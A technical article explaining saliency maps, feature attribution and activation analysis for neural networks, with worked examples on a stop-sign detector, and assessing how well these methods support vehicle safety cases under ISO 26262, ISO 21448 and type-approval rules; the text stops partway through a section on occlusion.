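# Saliency maps, feature attribution and activation analysis as explanations of neural networks, and their readiness for vehicle safety certification

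## The three kinds of explanation and what vehicle safety assurance asks for

Feature attribution, saliency maps and activation analysis are methods for explaining what a neural network computes. Feature attribution scores each element of an input (a pixel, a region of an image, a sensor value) by how much it contributes to one output of the network. A saliency map shows the feature attribution for an image as a heat map drawn over it. Activation analysis includes every method that uses the values a network computes between input and output to explain, test or monitor it. Engineers mostly use all three post hoc, meaning after training, on networks that were not designed to be understood.

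Carmakers use neural networks to find pedestrians, lanes and signs, and their safety engineers have to show that a car containing one is acceptably safe. In *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on explanation methods for automated driving and judged them essential but not sufficient for showing this. How far that judgement holds depends on what the methods measure and what vehicle safety assurance requires.

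### From an image to a score

In a simplified example, a camera network detects stop signs. Another part of the system has already cut a 64-by-64-pixel patch out of the camera frame, so the network only has to identify what the patch shows. With three colour values per pixel, the patch enters the network as 12,288 numbers, which pass through a stack of layers, each a set of many small units. A unit in the first layer multiplies the values in a small window of the patch by its weights, then adds the products and a constant. It outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. That output is the unit's activation for this patch. Units in the second layer do the same arithmetic on the activations of the first, and so on through the later layers.

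A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the network's weights. It compares the network's outputs with the correct labels over many thousands of patches and adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error. Units in early layers usually come to respond to edges and areas of colour, and units in later layers to larger arrangements, perhaps white strokes on a red background. A unit need not match anything that people have a word for. The last layer produces one number per class ("stop sign", "speed limit", "neither"), and a final step scales these numbers to between 0 and 1. If the scaled number for "stop sign" is 0.96, for example, that is the score that an explanation has to account for.

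Many explanation methods start from the gradient, which measures how the score changes with small changes in the pixels. For example, suppose a toy network with two pixels and one unit has activation $h = \max(0,\ 2x_1 - x_2)$ and score $s = 3h$, without the final scaling. With $x_1 = 0.8$ and $x_2 = 0.3$, the activation is 1.3 and the score is 3.9. Brightening the first pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.06, a slope of 6, while brightening the second by the same amount lowers it by 0.03, a slope of −3. The gradient is the list of these slopes, here (6, −3).

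A slope describes sensitivity at one point only. If the first pixel is darkened to 0.1, the unit's sum turns negative, its activation drops to zero, and both slopes become zero. A slope is also not yet a share of the score. One simple way to get shares is to multiply each slope by its pixel's value, which gives 4.8 for the first pixel and −0.9 for the second, adding up to the score of 3.9. The stop-sign network has 12,288 inputs instead of two, but the same principle applies. Backpropagation, the procedure already used in training, computes all the slopes in one backward pass.

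Feature attribution and saliency maps relate a network's output to its inputs by giving each input a score, but they reveal little about the steps in between. Activation analysis examines those steps. An engineer might use it to check which image patches activate a given unit most strongly, whether the test set ever activated that unit, or whether current activations resemble those from training. The categories overlap somewhat, since some saliency methods compute their heat maps from the activations of a late layer.

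### Local and global, faithful and plausible

A saliency map for the patch that scored 0.96 is a local explanation because it concerns one decision. A global explanation concerns the model as a whole, such as the finding that the detector depends on the colour red and therefore tends to miss faded signs. Activation analysis can provide either kind. Engineers often try to build a global explanation by looking for a pattern across many saliency maps, but this works only to the extent that the sample of patches is representative. The difference between local and global matters for safety because the claims that need assurance are nearly always about the detector's general behaviour rather than its response to one photograph.

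Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation looks right to a person, and faithfulness is the degree to which it matches what the model actually computes. Neither guarantees the other. Suppose almost every stop sign in the training data stood beside a white stop line on the road, and the network came to rely on the line. The line is then a spurious feature, meaning that it correlates with the right answer in the training data but does not make that answer right. Suppose also that an engineer's saliency method tends to highlight strong edges regardless of how the network uses them. The map highlights the sign's octagonal outline, and the engineer, who also recognises stop signs by their shape, accepts the explanation even though the network relies on the line.

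An experiment would expose the error. Painting out the stop line would lower the score from 0.96 to 0.20, while covering the sign and leaving the line visible would leave it at 0.90. The map was plausible but unfaithful, and it did harm because the investigation stopped too early. A faithful map of the same network would have highlighted the tarmac and looked broken, but it would have been far more useful because it would have revealed the detector's defect before the car met a junction with a sign and no line.

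### Malfunction, insufficiency and the safety case

Safety engineers analyse the same detector in the opposite direction, starting with a harm, such as a car running through a junction, and working back to its possible causes. Most of those causes fall under one of two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

The ISO 26262 series, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), addresses hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. It adapts IEC 61508, a general standard for such systems, to road vehicles. In the stop-sign detector, a malfunction might be a faulty memory chip that corrupts a weight (a random hardware failure) or a programming error that drops every tenth frame (a systematic failure).

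The standard requires more effort where the danger is greater. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes how engineers rate each hazardous event by its severity, by exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the event could do harm) and by controllability (how well the people involved could still avert the harm). Together the ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A, the least demanding, to D, the most. The top rating on all three gives D, and each step down on any of them lowers the level by one, until ordinary quality management is enough. Failing to stop at a busy junction could well reach D in a car without a driver, while an attentive driver who can brake would improve controllability and lower the level. An ASIL sets how rigorous the development and checking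 must be and does not measure how well the detector performs.

The car can also miss the sign when every chip and every line of code works as designed. With a low sun directly behind the sign, the score drops to 0.2 and the car drives on. Because nothing has malfunctioned, the hazard falls outside ISO 26262, which assumes that the function is safe as long as it works as intended. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF, 2022), covers such cases. ISO currently lists it as due for revision.

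The central term is functional insufficiency, a limitation that can cause harm although nothing is broken. ISO (2022) distinguishes an insufficiency of specification, such as an uncommon road sign that the specification omits, from a performance insufficiency, such as a sensor with too short a range. An insufficiency causes harm when a triggering condition activates it, as the low sun did. In ISO's example of a triggering condition, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for the vehicle ahead and brakes hard. Misuse can also be a trigger. If a driver switches on a highway function in town, the car may not react to a stop sign, because the town lies outside the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the maker designed the function.

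Learned networks fit ISO 21448 better than they fit ISO 26262. ISO notes in the introduction that poor perception, lack of robustness and unexpected decisions are particularly relevant to systems that use machine learning, and it assigns the functional insufficiencies of AI algorithms to ISO 21448. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) traces such insufficiencies to biased or incomplete training data, failures on new events and inconsistent behaviour on similar inputs. It also describes how the standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas, by whether they are known or unknown and hazardous or not. Applying the standard means reducing the risk from both hazardous areas.

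An explanation tool could plausibly help here. A faithful map that highlights the stop line would reveal that a sign without a line is a hazard, which engineers could then test and repair. An unfaithful map would leave that hazard unknown.

ISO 21448 requires the developer to justify an acceptance criterion for residual risk, for example one accident in a given number of kilometres. It also calls for a validation target to show that the criterion is met, such as a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour. Kuznietsov and colleagues point out that no ready-made criteria of this kind exist for AI functions.

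The results of all this work go into a safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. For the stop-sign detector, the top claim might be that missed signs do not create an unreasonable risk within the operational design domain. Narrower supporting claims would be that the training data cover the relevant weather, that tests found an acceptable miss rate, and that the detector responds to the sign and not to its surroundings. A saliency map would most naturally serve as evidence for the last of these claims. An assessor would then have to ask how anyone knows that the map is faithful and that the tool that produced it can be trusted.

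### Three meanings of certification

People who ask whether these tools are ready for "certification" may have any of three procedures in mind, with different judges and different consequences.

Conformity to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 is voluntary. A company may assess itself or pay an outside firm to do so, and the resulting certificate does not by itself give anyone the right to sell a car. A company that claims conformity to a standard commits only to its normative text, which contains the binding requirements. Informative text, including all four annexes of ISO 21448, is guidance.

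Type approval is a legal act by a public authority. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), a manufacturer must convince an approval authority that a type of vehicle satisfies the relevant administrative provisions and technical requirements before the first sale. Once the authority has certified the type, the manufacturer issues a certificate of conformity for each car, stating that it matches the approved type.

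The United States has no such step. Its road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), issues no approvals. NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2025) explains that manufacturers themselves certify, with "reasonable care", that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards. NHTSA's compliance office checks afterwards by buying new cars from dealers and having contract laboratories test them, according to the agency's *OVSC Mission*. By law, each federal standard must use objective terms, so any future American rule about explanations would have to as well.

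The newest international rules cover both legal systems. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, with identical texts under two treaties, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Countries in the 1958 agreement accept one another's approvals, but the 1998 agreement, through which the United States, Canada and China voted for the rules, has no mutual recognition. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) expected the rules to enter into force within about a month, whereas an official of the responsible working party told reporters January 2027. Under either treaty, manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk. According to a meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the drafts relied more on safety management, the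 safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks. This approach allows many kinds of evidence but doesn't settle which kinds an assessor should trust.

### A network without a specification to review

All three procedures work only if someone can compare a product with a description of what it should do. For ordinary software, the comparison under ISO 26262 is detailed. Salako and Muhammad list a specification of the software safety requirements, verification of each software unit and of the integrated software, and tests of the software embedded in the vehicle. For example, a requirement to brake when the stop line is nearer than a given distance corresponds to a few lines of code. A reviewer can read those lines, trace them to the requirement and test them on either side of the threshold.

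The stop-sign network has no such lines. Its code multiplies and adds, and a reviewer could find every routine correct without learning anything about stop signs. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, and no identifiable group of weights corresponds to a requirement such as "recognise the sign when snow hides a third of it". Engineers can still set and test requirements for the whole network, such as a maximum miss rate at 50 metres in daylight, but they cannot divide such a requirement among the units and check each one. The network learned what counts as a stop sign only from labelled examples, which include stop lines.

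Kuznietsov and colleagues concluded that complex safety-relevant systems cannot rely fully on black boxes, which they called "not currently certifiable". They were writing before ISO completed ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles that Salako and Muhammad describe as tailoring and extending both older standards for AI elements. It gives engineers a framework for the safety argument but does not make a network's weights any easier to interpret. Engineers still have to infer whether the score of 0.96 depends on the octagon or on the stop line, either from tests of outward behaviour or from an explanation that may not be faithful to the network.

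## Saliency maps computed from gradients

The simplest way to check whether the stop-sign score depends on the octagon or on the stop line is to draw the gradient as an image. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) did this for a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Most later methods were designed to fix a fault in an earlier one. The fixes usually add a setting, such as a noise level or a reference image, and changing that setting changes the map.

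### The plain gradient

Simonyan and colleagues began with a linear model, in which each pixel has one fixed weight and the size of the weight measures how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to any particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates its score:

$$S(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The list $w$ is the gradient, with three slopes for each pixel, one per colour value. Simonyan and colleagues set each pixel's brightness on the map to the largest of its three slopes, ignoring sign. Slightly changing the colour of a bright pixel would move the score a lot, up or down.

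"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" used the raw class score rather than the output of softmax, which scales the scores to between 0 and 1. Softmax makes each class's output depend on the scores of all the others, so the output for "stop sign" can rise merely because the evidence for "speed limit" has weakened. Softmax also shrinks the gradient when the output is near 1. At 0.96, a small rise in the raw score lifts the output by only 0.96 × 0.04, or about 4%, of that rise. Anyone comparing two maps needs to know which score each was computed from.

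Plain gradient maps contain information about location. Simonyan and colleagues trained their network only on image labels, but they could draw boxes around objects by growing regions outward from the brightest 5% of pixels. In a 2013 competition, this method had an error rate of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained with location labels. The competition measured only whether the boxes landed on the objects, so it did not test the maps' faithfulness to the network.

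The maps are also noisy, with bright pixels scattered over sky and road. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) favoured the explanation that slopes fluctuate with changes to the image that are too small to matter. They also considered that the network might really depend on scattered pixels, or that the slope might be a poor measure of importance. To illustrate the fluctuations, they tracked the slopes of a single pixel while gradually adding noise too faint for a person to see. The slopes changed considerably, even though the network classified every image along the way correctly.

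A plain gradient map therefore only supports a claim about tiny changes to one image, so it doesn't show what would happen after a large change such as painting out the stop line.

### SmoothGrad

If the slopes fluctuate, an average over nearby images should be more stable than the slope at one point. SmoothGrad makes $n$ copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, and averages their gradient maps $M$:

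$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M(x + \epsilon_i), \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

Smilkov and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked well, and that using more than about 50 copies made little visible difference. They inspected 200 randomly chosen images by eye and judged the smoothed maps consistently more coherent than plain ones. They acknowledged that they had no ground truth to compare with. Their result is evidence that the smoothed maps look plausible, but if the network used scattered pixels, smoothing could erase a correct finding.

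The noise that SmoothGrad adds can push very dark or very bright pixels outside the valid brightness range. In half of the noisy copies, for example, a fully black pixel gets a negative value, which no camera produces. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes up to 12.62% of the remaining noise in SmoothGrad maps to these out-of-range samples.

A saliency map's appearance also depends on how it is drawn. A dark ball on a bright background produces negative gradients and a bright ball on a dark background positive ones, so Smilkov and colleagues found absolute values clearer for photographs. They also capped the map's brightest pixels at the 99th percentile, because a few extreme values can turn the rest of the map black. Some methods multiply the gradients by the pixel values, which sharpens the map, but the added sharpness may come from the photograph. A black-and-white edge in the photograph can produce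 an edge on the map even where the gradient has none, and the outline of a stop sign has many such edges.

### Integrated Gradients

Averaging over small disturbances does not help when the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a minimal case with one input, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is the usual name for $\max(0, z)$:

$$F(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

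As $x$ rises from 0 to 1, the score rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, which would suggest that $x$ does not matter, even though setting $x$ to 0 would drop the score to 0. SmoothGrad with a standard deviation of 0.2 also returns practically 0, because almost every noisy copy of the input stays above 1, where the score is flat. This fault, called saturation, is awkward for safety work because one would expect it in confident detections.

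Integrated Gradients measures the slope all the way from a baseline $x'$, a reference input such as a black image, to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_{0}^{1} \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

With a black baseline, the image at $\alpha = 0.3$ is the photograph at 30% brightness. In the one-input case with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the integral is 0.5. Multiplying the integral by 2, the distance from baseline to input, gives an attribution of 1, which is the full rise in the score.

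The attributions always add up to the difference between the score of the input and the score of the baseline, a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

If a black patch scores 0.01 and the stop-sign patch 0.96, the attributions of all 12,288 inputs should sum to 0.95. Engineers can use this total to check the computation, which approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. With three equal steps in the one-input case, the result is 0.67 instead of 1, so three steps are too few. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the correct total, although a translation network needed up to 1,000. Completeness determines the total but not how the method divides it among the pixels, and a later theorem shows limits on what complete methods can reveal.

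Sundararajan and colleagues chose Integrated Gradients by axioms because they did not trust the available tests. If someone alters the highlighted pixels and the resulting score is unexpected, the cause may be the unnatural image, the network or the attribution method, and they knew of no test that could distinguish these. One axiom, sensitivity, requires that if a single input differs from the baseline and the score differs too, that input gets a non-zero attribution. Another, implementation invariance, requires identical attributions for two networks that give the same output for every input. The plain gradient violates sensitivity, as the one-input case shows, while Integrated Gradients satisfies both axioms. Satisfying them rules out certain errors by the method but does not establish that the resulting attributions answer an engineer's question.

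The choice of path also affects the attributions. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plotted the output of an image network along the path from black to the full photograph. The score rose at small values of $\alpha$ and then barely changed. Most of the attribution for a daylight scene can therefore come from very dark versions of it, which may be unlike anything in the training data. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) replaces the straight path, on which all pixels brighten together, with one that brightens the least important pixels first. For a photograph of a flower pot, this reduced the noise outside the pot.

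### How the baseline changes the map

The shares Integrated Gradients assigns to pixels depend on the baseline. For the two-pixel network from the introduction, with score $s = 3\max(0,\ 2x_1 - x_2)$ and input (0.8, 0.3), a black baseline (0, 0) gives 4.8 and −0.9, the same shares as slope times pixel value. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, states that the two methods coincide for a zero baseline whenever scaling all inputs by a positive factor scales the score by the same factor.

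With a white baseline (1, 1), the starting score is 3 and the attributions become −1.2 and 2.1, so both signs flip. Darkening the first pixel from white lowers the score, while darkening the second raises it. Both sets of attributions are correct, but they measure changes from different baselines, so a reader needs to know the baseline to interpret a heat map.

The factor $(x_i - x_i')$ also means that any pixel matching the baseline gets an attribution of exactly zero, however much the network depends on it. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) showed on photographs that Integrated Gradients with a black baseline failed to highlight black pixels. In medical imaging, a black baseline gives melanomas almost no importance because they are dark, so *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) used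 random baselines instead.

A black baseline would tend to hide a pedestrian's dark coat, and a white one would hide a white stop line, the spurious feature that the engineer in the running example needs to see.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compares several alternative baselines, each with a drawback. One is the image farthest from the photograph within the valid pixel range. None of the photograph's pixels can match it, but it contains much information about the original and so does not represent missing information. A blurred copy looks more like missing information, but it favours fine detail, because pixels that resemble their neighbours hardly change under blurring. In an image of random noise, a few pixels will match the photograph by chance. Averaging over many baselines removes the effect of these chance matches, and a method called expected gradients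 does this with baselines drawn from a dataset. The engineer then has to justify the dataset. For a stop-sign detector, road scenes without signs would be a sensible choice, but only if they include the same junctions and stop lines in the right proportion.

An Integrated Gradients map divides the change in the network's score among the pixels, for one baseline, one image and one path between them. A dark area on the map does not show that the network ignored those pixels.

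### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Integrated Gradients needs a baseline image and dozens of backward passes. An older method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), explicitly uses neither. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the score itself, which they call the relevance of the output, and divide it among the units of the layer below. Those units divide their shares among the units below them, and so on down to the pixels. Each layer's relevance has to add up to the same total. In the basic rule, unit $j$, with activation $a_j$, contributes $c_{jk} = a_j w_{jk}$ to each unit $k$ above it, where $w_{jk}$ is the connecting weight, and receives a matching share of that unit's relevance:

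$$R_j = \sum_k R_k\, \frac{c_{jk}}{\sum_i c_{ik}}$$

In the two-pixel network, the one hidden unit is assigned the whole score of 3.9. The pixels contributed 1.6 and −0.3 to that unit, for a sum of 1.3, so dividing the score in proportion gives them 4.8 and −0.9. Multiplying slope by pixel value gave the same result. *ECQx* (2021) notes that in deep ReLU networks the basic rule generally gives results similar to those of that simpler method, with the same noise.

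The rule also becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If they were 1.6 and −1.59, the denominator would be 0.01 and the pixels would receive 160 and −159 times the unit's relevance. The epsilon rule adds a small constant to the size of the denominator to prevent this. The alpha-beta rule, whose formula *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives, treats positive contributions ($c^{+}$) and negative ones ($c^{-}$) separately:

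$$R_j = \sum_k R_k \left( \alpha\, \frac{c_{jk}^{+}}{\sum_i c_{ik}^{+}} - \beta\, \frac{c_{jk}^{-}}{\sum_i c_{ik}^{-}} \right), \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1,\ \beta \ge 0$$

The table compares the results for the two-pixel network, applying each LRP rule to the step from the hidden unit to the pixels.

| Method | First pixel | Second pixel | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 4.8 | −0.9 | 3.9 |
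| Integrated Gradients, white baseline | −1.2 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| LRP, basic rule | 4.8 | −0.9 | 3.9 |
| LRP, α = 2, β = 1 | 7.8 | −3.9 | 3.9 |
| LRP, α = 1, β = 0 | 3.9 | 0 | 3.9 |

All three LRP rules conserve the total, but the second pixel counts strongly against the class under one rule, slightly against it under another and not at all under the third. Bach and colleagues defined LRP as a set of constraints that many algorithms can satisfy, and they constructed one such algorithm that conserves the total while making every input count in favour of whatever the network predicted.

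In practice, engineers use different rules for different layers. According to *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods* (2023), the basic rule suits the upper layers and the epsilon rule suits the middle ones. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* reports that α = 2, β = 1 worked well on one image network, while α = 1, β = 0 was more stable on a deeper one. With β = 0, however, parts of a network that contributed only negatively might receive no relevance, according to *ECQx*. *EVO-LRP* (2025) uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for rule settings that score well on a stated objective. This replaces personal judgement in choosing the rules, but an engineer who uses the resulting settings also accepts that objective.

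Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different answers for networks with identical behaviour. Their example uses two small networks:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$$

$f$ and $g$ agree on every input. At (3, 1) both output 1, and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline attributes 1.5 and −0.5 to the inputs in both cases. LRP, if it gives no relevance to the constants, yields 1.5 and −0.5 for $f$ but 2 and −1 for $g$. An assessor therefore cannot infer from two different LRP maps that two detectors behave differently on the road, even if, as a defender of LRP could argue, an explanation of the computation ought to reflect how the network performs it. LRP maps are comparable only under the same rules, and even then they may differ because the networks compute the same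 function in different ways.

### Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM

Guided backpropagation instead changes how the backward pass treats ReLU units. Ordinary backpropagation lets a slope through a ReLU unit only if the unit was active for this image. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) added the condition that the slope arriving from above must also be positive. Suppose the two-pixel network gains a second hidden unit $h_2 = \max(0, x_2)$ and the score becomes $s = 3h_1 - 2h_2$. The true gradient at (0.8, 0.3) is (6, −5). Guided backpropagation blocks the −2 at $h_2$ and returns (6, −3), so the map omits the evidence that $h_2$ provides against the class.

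Guided backpropagation produces crisp pictures, but Springenberg and colleagues themselves stated that it does not compute a true gradient. The maps also hardly depend on the class. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) produced guided backpropagation maps for "cat" and for "dog" from one photograph containing both animals, and the two were nearly identical. They also showed 43 online workers maps of images with two labelled objects and asked which object each map depicted. With guided backpropagation, the workers were right in 44% of cases, no better than guessing between two options. A map that looks the same for "stop sign" and "speed limit" cannot explain why the detector chose one of them. Later tests with randomised weights added to the doubts about the method.

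Grad-CAM repairs this by giving up resolution. It works on the last convolutional layer, which consists of channels, each a small grid holding one unit's activation at every position in the image. For each channel $k$ it averages the slopes of the class score $y$ over the grid's $Z$ cells to get a weight. It then adds up the channels by weight and removes negative values:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

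Take a grid of 2 by 2 cells and two channels, with these activations and slopes:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},\quad \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix},\quad \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^2} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.5 & -0.2 \\ -0.3 & -0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The weights are the averages, 0.5 and −0.3. The top-left cell gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.7, and the whole calculation gives

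$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.7 & -0.9 \\ 0.5 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix} \;\xrightarrow{\ \mathrm{ReLU}\ }\; \begin{pmatrix} 1.7 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The left half of the map lights up, most strongly at the top. The right half counted against the class, but on the finished map it looks the same as an area with no influence. Selvaraju and colleagues suggest reversing the signs of the slopes to show areas that count against the class. Here, that would give the right half values of 0.9 and 0.6.

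In VGG-16, a widely used image network, the last convolutional grid has 14 by 14 cells for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. The 64-by-64 stop-sign patch would get a map of sixteen numbers. In a full frame from a camera with a focal length equivalent to 1,500 pixels, a sign 75 centimetres wide and 75 metres away is 15 pixels across, smaller than one cell. The software interpolates the grid to draw a smooth heat map, which turns a single bright cell into a blob about 32 pixels wide. The blob covers the red face, the lettering and the top of the post, so the map cannot distinguish between them.

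A bright cell does not prove that the evidence came from the pixels underneath, because each activation in that layer of VGG-16 draws on a window nearly 200 pixels wide. If the sign stands two metres above the road, the stop line beside it lies about 40 pixels lower in the frame, well inside the window, so the cell over the sign can be bright because of the line.

Engineers sometimes multiply the enlarged Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map to recover detail. This combination raised the workers' accuracy from 44% to 61%, but its fine lines still come from guided backpropagation, which barely distinguishes between classes.

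Selvaraju and colleagues measured Grad-CAM's faithfulness by comparing its maps with the score changes caused by masking patches of the image. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM's correlation was higher but still weak, since 1 would be perfect agreement. In another experiment, they imperceptibly altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that the network reported an airliner with more than 99.99% confidence. The Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" still highlighted the cat, although the score for that class had fallen to about $10^{-16}$. They presented this as robustness, but it also means that a well-placed map for "stop sign" is no evidence that the detector would report a stop sign.

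Grad-CAM has nevertheless helped correct a biased network. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses, and the maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network was relying on gender. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added images of male nurses and female doctors, accuracy on test images rose from 82% to 90%. Both findings supported this explanation. If a map highlights a stop line, an engineer could likewise check the training images and retrain the network to test whether it relies on the line.

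### Vision transformers

Many newer image networks are vision transformers. They cut the image into square patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers called a token. Attention layers then mix the tokens, using weights that the network computes separately for each image.

The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients need only the network's gradients, so they work on vision transformers without changes. For Grad-CAM, engineers have to arrange the tokens back into a grid, which is as coarse as that of VGG-16 when the patches are 16 pixels wide. If the network computes its final score from a separate summary token, the gradients for the image tokens in the last layer are all zero and the Grad-CAM map is blank, so engineers have to use an earlier layer.

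LRP needs more adaptation, because attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the image. If the two quantities are 2 and 3, multiplying each by its slope assigns 6 to each, a total of 12, although the output is 6. Treating the mixing weight as a constant and passing all the relevance to the other factor restores the correct total, as does giving each factor half. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that the epsilon rule works well for transformers that process text, whereas alpha-beta and related rules have suited the convolutional layers of image networks better. It also shows how to compute the rule with α = 1 and β = 0 as a modified form of gradient times input, so that ordinary training software can run it. A vision transformer shares its architecture with the text models and its type of input with the image networks,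 so an engineer cannot simply reuse the settings from either.

### Choosing what to explain in a detector

In the running example, another part of the system has already cut out the patch, but a complete detector has to find the sign in the whole frame. It typically produces thousands of candidate boxes, each with four coordinates and a score for every class. It discards boxes that score below a threshold and then removes duplicates, usually by keeping the highest-scoring box, deleting others of the same class that overlap it heavily, and repeating this with the boxes that remain. To apply any of the methods above, someone must first choose a single number from all this output.

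The engineer first has to choose the box whose score the map will explain. Suppose a junction has one stop sign on the left and one on the right, and one channel has an activation of 3 at each. The score of the left box has a slope of 0.8 at the left cell and 0 at the right one. Grad-CAM averages the slopes to 0.4 and gives both cells 1.2, so the map for the left sign also highlights the right sign. Multiplying each activation by the slope at its own cell would give 2.4 and 0, which highlights only the left sign. *ODAM* (2023) uses gradients to produce a separate heat map for each detected object, not just for each class. It works on detectors that predict boxes directly and on those that first propose regions and then classify them.

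A saliency map also depends on which output it is computed for. The position of a box edge can matter as much as the class score if the car estimates distance from the size of the box. *ODAM* can draw a map for each predicted attribute. The evidence for "this is a stop sign" and for "its left edge is here" may lie in different pixels, so a reassuring map for the class doesn't show that the predicted location rests on the right evidence.

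Some detectors first propose regions and then classify each one. The second stage usually uses only the activations inside the proposed region, and most software treats the region's coordinates as fixed when it computes gradients. A Grad-CAM map drawn from those activations is therefore always dark outside the region. If the first stage proposed the region because of the stop line, the map of the class score will not show this.

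Duplicate removal is a yes-or-no step, so it has no useful gradient. Suppose two boxes on the same sign score 0.96 and 0.91, and the detector deletes the second. An engineer can explain the 0.96 by computing its gradient before the deletion and using the final output only to identify the surviving box, but can't produce such a map for the deletion itself. *ODAM* includes a variant that compares the heat maps of overlapping boxes to decide whether they show one object or two. It is used with a training scheme that makes maps agree for the same object and differ for different ones. Maps from a detector trained this way are evidence about that detector, not about an earlier version trained without the scheme.

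When the detector misses a sign, the case that matters most for safety, there may be no surviving box to explain. If low sun has pushed the score down to 0.2, the engineer can find the candidate box nearest to the sign and compute a saliency map for its score. But the detector may have scored the sign at 0.9 and then deleted its box as a duplicate of a neighbouring sign's box. A saliency map for that score would look normal. To find the cause, the engineer would have to inspect the list of deleted boxes, or cover the neighbouring sign and run the detector again.

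## Attribution by changing the input, and Shapley values

A simple form of feature attribution is to change part of the input, for example by covering the neighbouring sign, then run the detector again and record how much its score changes. This does not require gradients, so a carmaker could do it even if the supplier keeps the detector's weights secret. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) treats removal as the common basis of many explanation methods. These methods differ in which parts they remove together, what they replace them with and how they turn the resulting scores into one number per part.

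The last of these choices is difficult because one feature's effect can depend on which others are present. Suppose a stop-sign detector scores 0 when the input contains neither the sign's red colour nor its octagonal shape, 0.2 with the colour alone, 0.5 with the shape alone and 0.9 with both. The colour adds 0.2 when the shape is missing and 0.4 when the shape is present, and methods differ in how they reduce these two values to one number.

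### Occlusion

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus asked whether a classifier locates the object or just uses its surroundings, as with the octagon and the stop line. They moved a grey square across the photograph and monitored the classifier's output. Plotting the drop in score at each position gives a heat map. On the 64-by-64 stop-sign patch, a 16-pixel square moving in steps of 4 pixels has 13 positions across and 13 down, so the map takes 169 runs.

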